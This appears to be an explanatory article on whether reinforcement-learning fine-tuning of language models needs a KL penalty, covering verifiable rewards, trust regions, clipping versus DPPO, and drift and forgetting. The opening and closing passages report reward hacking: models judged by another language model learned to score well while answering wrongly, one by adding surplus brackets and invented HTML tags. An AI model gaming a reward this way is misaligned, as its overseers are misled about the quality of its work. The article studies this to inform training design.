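With the checker, removing the KL penalty helped the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one. With a language model as judge and no penalty, the larger model learned to produce responses that scored well but were almost always wrong. The smaller model did this by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage to the larger model, even though the researchers hadn't tuned its β of 0.05 for these tasks. Dropping the penalty is therefore much safer with some "verifiable" rewards than with others.

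A reliable checker doesn't guarantee steady progress at every difficulty level. On a harder set of mathematics problems, training without a penalty raised accuracy in the most difficult categories from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, but accuracy fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. In the easiest categories, it rose from 83.0% to 87.9% over the whole run. A gradient penalty avoided the decline. The comparison didn't include a KL penalty, so it doesn't show whether one would have helped.

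The other argument is that long reasoning has to depart from the starting model. A KL penalty on a whole response grows with the response's length, while the reward for a correct answer stays at 1. With β = 0.05, the bound that Moya and colleagues derived keeps the KL within 20 nats. Over 5,000 tokens of reasoning, that averages at most 0.004 nats per token, which leaves little room for a new way of working through a problem.

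This argument is weaker than it looks, because a model can learn to solve problems more reliably without a large KL divergence from where it started. If the starting model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a policy that gives only its successful answers is 4.6 nats away, however long those answers are. At β = 0.05 the penalty would be 0.23, far less than the gain in reward. The argument does apply to problems that the starting model practically never solves, and to training that drifts in ways the reward doesn't require. Both may be common, and in those cases a penalty slows learning. Dropping the reference also removes the need for a second model in memory and an extra forward pass.

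Several laboratories have dropped the KL penalty. Lambert says in his lecture that GLM-5 removes it "to accelerate RL improvement", and that the recipe for Kimi K3 has neither a penalty nor a reference. He says the same of Kimi K2, but Ackermann and colleagues list K2 among the models that kept the penalty. They agree that the general trend is to drop it, and name GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as further examples.

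A penalty can still be useful when training is unstable. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained language models on command-line tasks that often take more than 20 rounds of commands and replies. Their runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but lowered the overall reward, so the final recipe uses β = 0. They give no figures for this trade-off, so it is hard to judge whether a smaller or temporary penalty would have been worthwhile.

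Ivison and colleagues gained more from changes that targeted the causes of the instability. The software that generates responses and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. Higher numerical precision in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch. Sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 and using a different limit on each update also made training more stable.

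### Limits on the size of each update

A recipe with β = 0 usually still has a trust region, which limits how far the policy moves from the model that generated the current batch. That model is at most a few updates old, whereas the reference in a KL penalty may be thousands of updates old. Kakkar and colleagues' objective has a separate term for each restraint, so setting β to zero leaves the trust region in place.

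PPO and GRPO set the limit by clipping. They divide a token's probability under the current policy by its probability when it was sampled, and the token stops contributing to the gradient once this ratio moves too far in the direction the update favours. Kakkar and colleagues allow ratios from 0.8 to 1.28. Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) instead excludes tokens for which the difference between the two probabilities is too large. Ivison and colleagues use DPPO with a threshold of 0.1.

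| Probability when sampled | Probability now | Ratio | Difference | Clipping at 0.8 and 1.28 | DPPO at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.0009 | Blocks a further rise | Allows it |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 0.15 | Blocks a further rise | Blocks it |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.15 | Allows a further fall | Blocks it |

A tiny numerical mismatch between the two programs can produce a huge ratio for rare tokens, so clipping discards useful rare tokens while allowing large changes to common ones. According to Lambert, a co-author of *TMAX*, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 also exclude tokens whose probabilities have drifted too far from the sampling model. He considers this the main concern of current regularisation work, particularly for models that use tools over many turns.

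A trust region and a KL penalty to a frozen reference cannot replace each other. A trust region limits the size of each update but not the total movement over many updates. If each update raises a token's probability by 28%, a token with a probability of one in a million becomes almost certain after 56 updates. The KL penalty would resist that total movement, but it cannot directly correct a mismatch between the sampling and training software because it never compares the two. It can still steady training indirectly, as it did in Shah and colleagues' asynchronous runs.

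If the reference never changes, the KL penalty limits the model's total drift. If the reference resets after every batch, it is the sampling model, and the penalty limits only the size of each update. The interval between resets sets the balance between these two effects, so a method that resets very often gives little protection against reward errors that build up slowly.

### How far training drifts without a penalty

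A model trained without a KL penalty may still stay fairly close to the reference it started from. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) argue in *RL's Razor* that on-policy methods, which learn from the current policy's own responses, favour solutions near the reference over equally good ones further away. The case where each response either passes or fails suggests why. Among all policies that always pass, the closest to the reference in reverse KL is the reference conditioned on passing. Reinforcement learning moves roughly towards that policy because it can only strengthen passing responses that the model already gives, whereas supervised fine-tuning moves towards whatever responses are in its dataset.

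Suppose the original model solves a programming problem in Python 9% of the time and in C 1% of the time, and fails otherwise. Here are three trained models that all succeed 90% of the time:

| Trained model | Python | C | Fails | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original mix of solutions | 81% | 9% | 10% | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Copies a dataset written mostly in C | 1% | 89% | 10% | 3.75 | 2.13 |
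| Has almost stopped using C | 89.9% | 0.1% | 10% | 1.85 | 1.79 |

The model that imitates the C dataset is further from the original in both directions, although it solves the problem no more often.

The correlation between forgetting and forward KL that Lambert cites (R² = 0.96) comes from *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues measured the KL on prompts from the new task, so one can estimate forgetting without testing every old skill. They also found that learning from the model's own responses fully explained why reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. Pushing down the probability of bad responses had no discernible effect on forgetting.

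Lambert also cites a study by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which models were trained to navigate streets using compass directions and then were tested with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised test accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3%. The study measures transfer to a changed task, not closeness to the original model, but it is further evidence that fine-tuning on outside examples can destroy skills that on-policy training leaves intact.

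Given these findings, setting β = 0 looks less risky. But they don't show that adding a penalty to an on-policy run would reduce forgetting further, since a penalty could lower the KL on the new task by blocking harmless changes. They also don't establish a limit on the drift, because a KL that stays moderate over a few thousand updates can keep growing in a longer run. Finally, they depend on responses coming from the current policy, a condition that asynchronous training meets less closely.

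A small KL is also weak evidence of variety. The last model in the table has almost stopped using one of its two ways of solving the problem, yet its KL is almost the same as that of the model that kept both. On-policy training also doesn't correct a faulty reward. The policy that fell from 37.5% to 1.9% accuracy under a language-model judge was trained only on its own responses.
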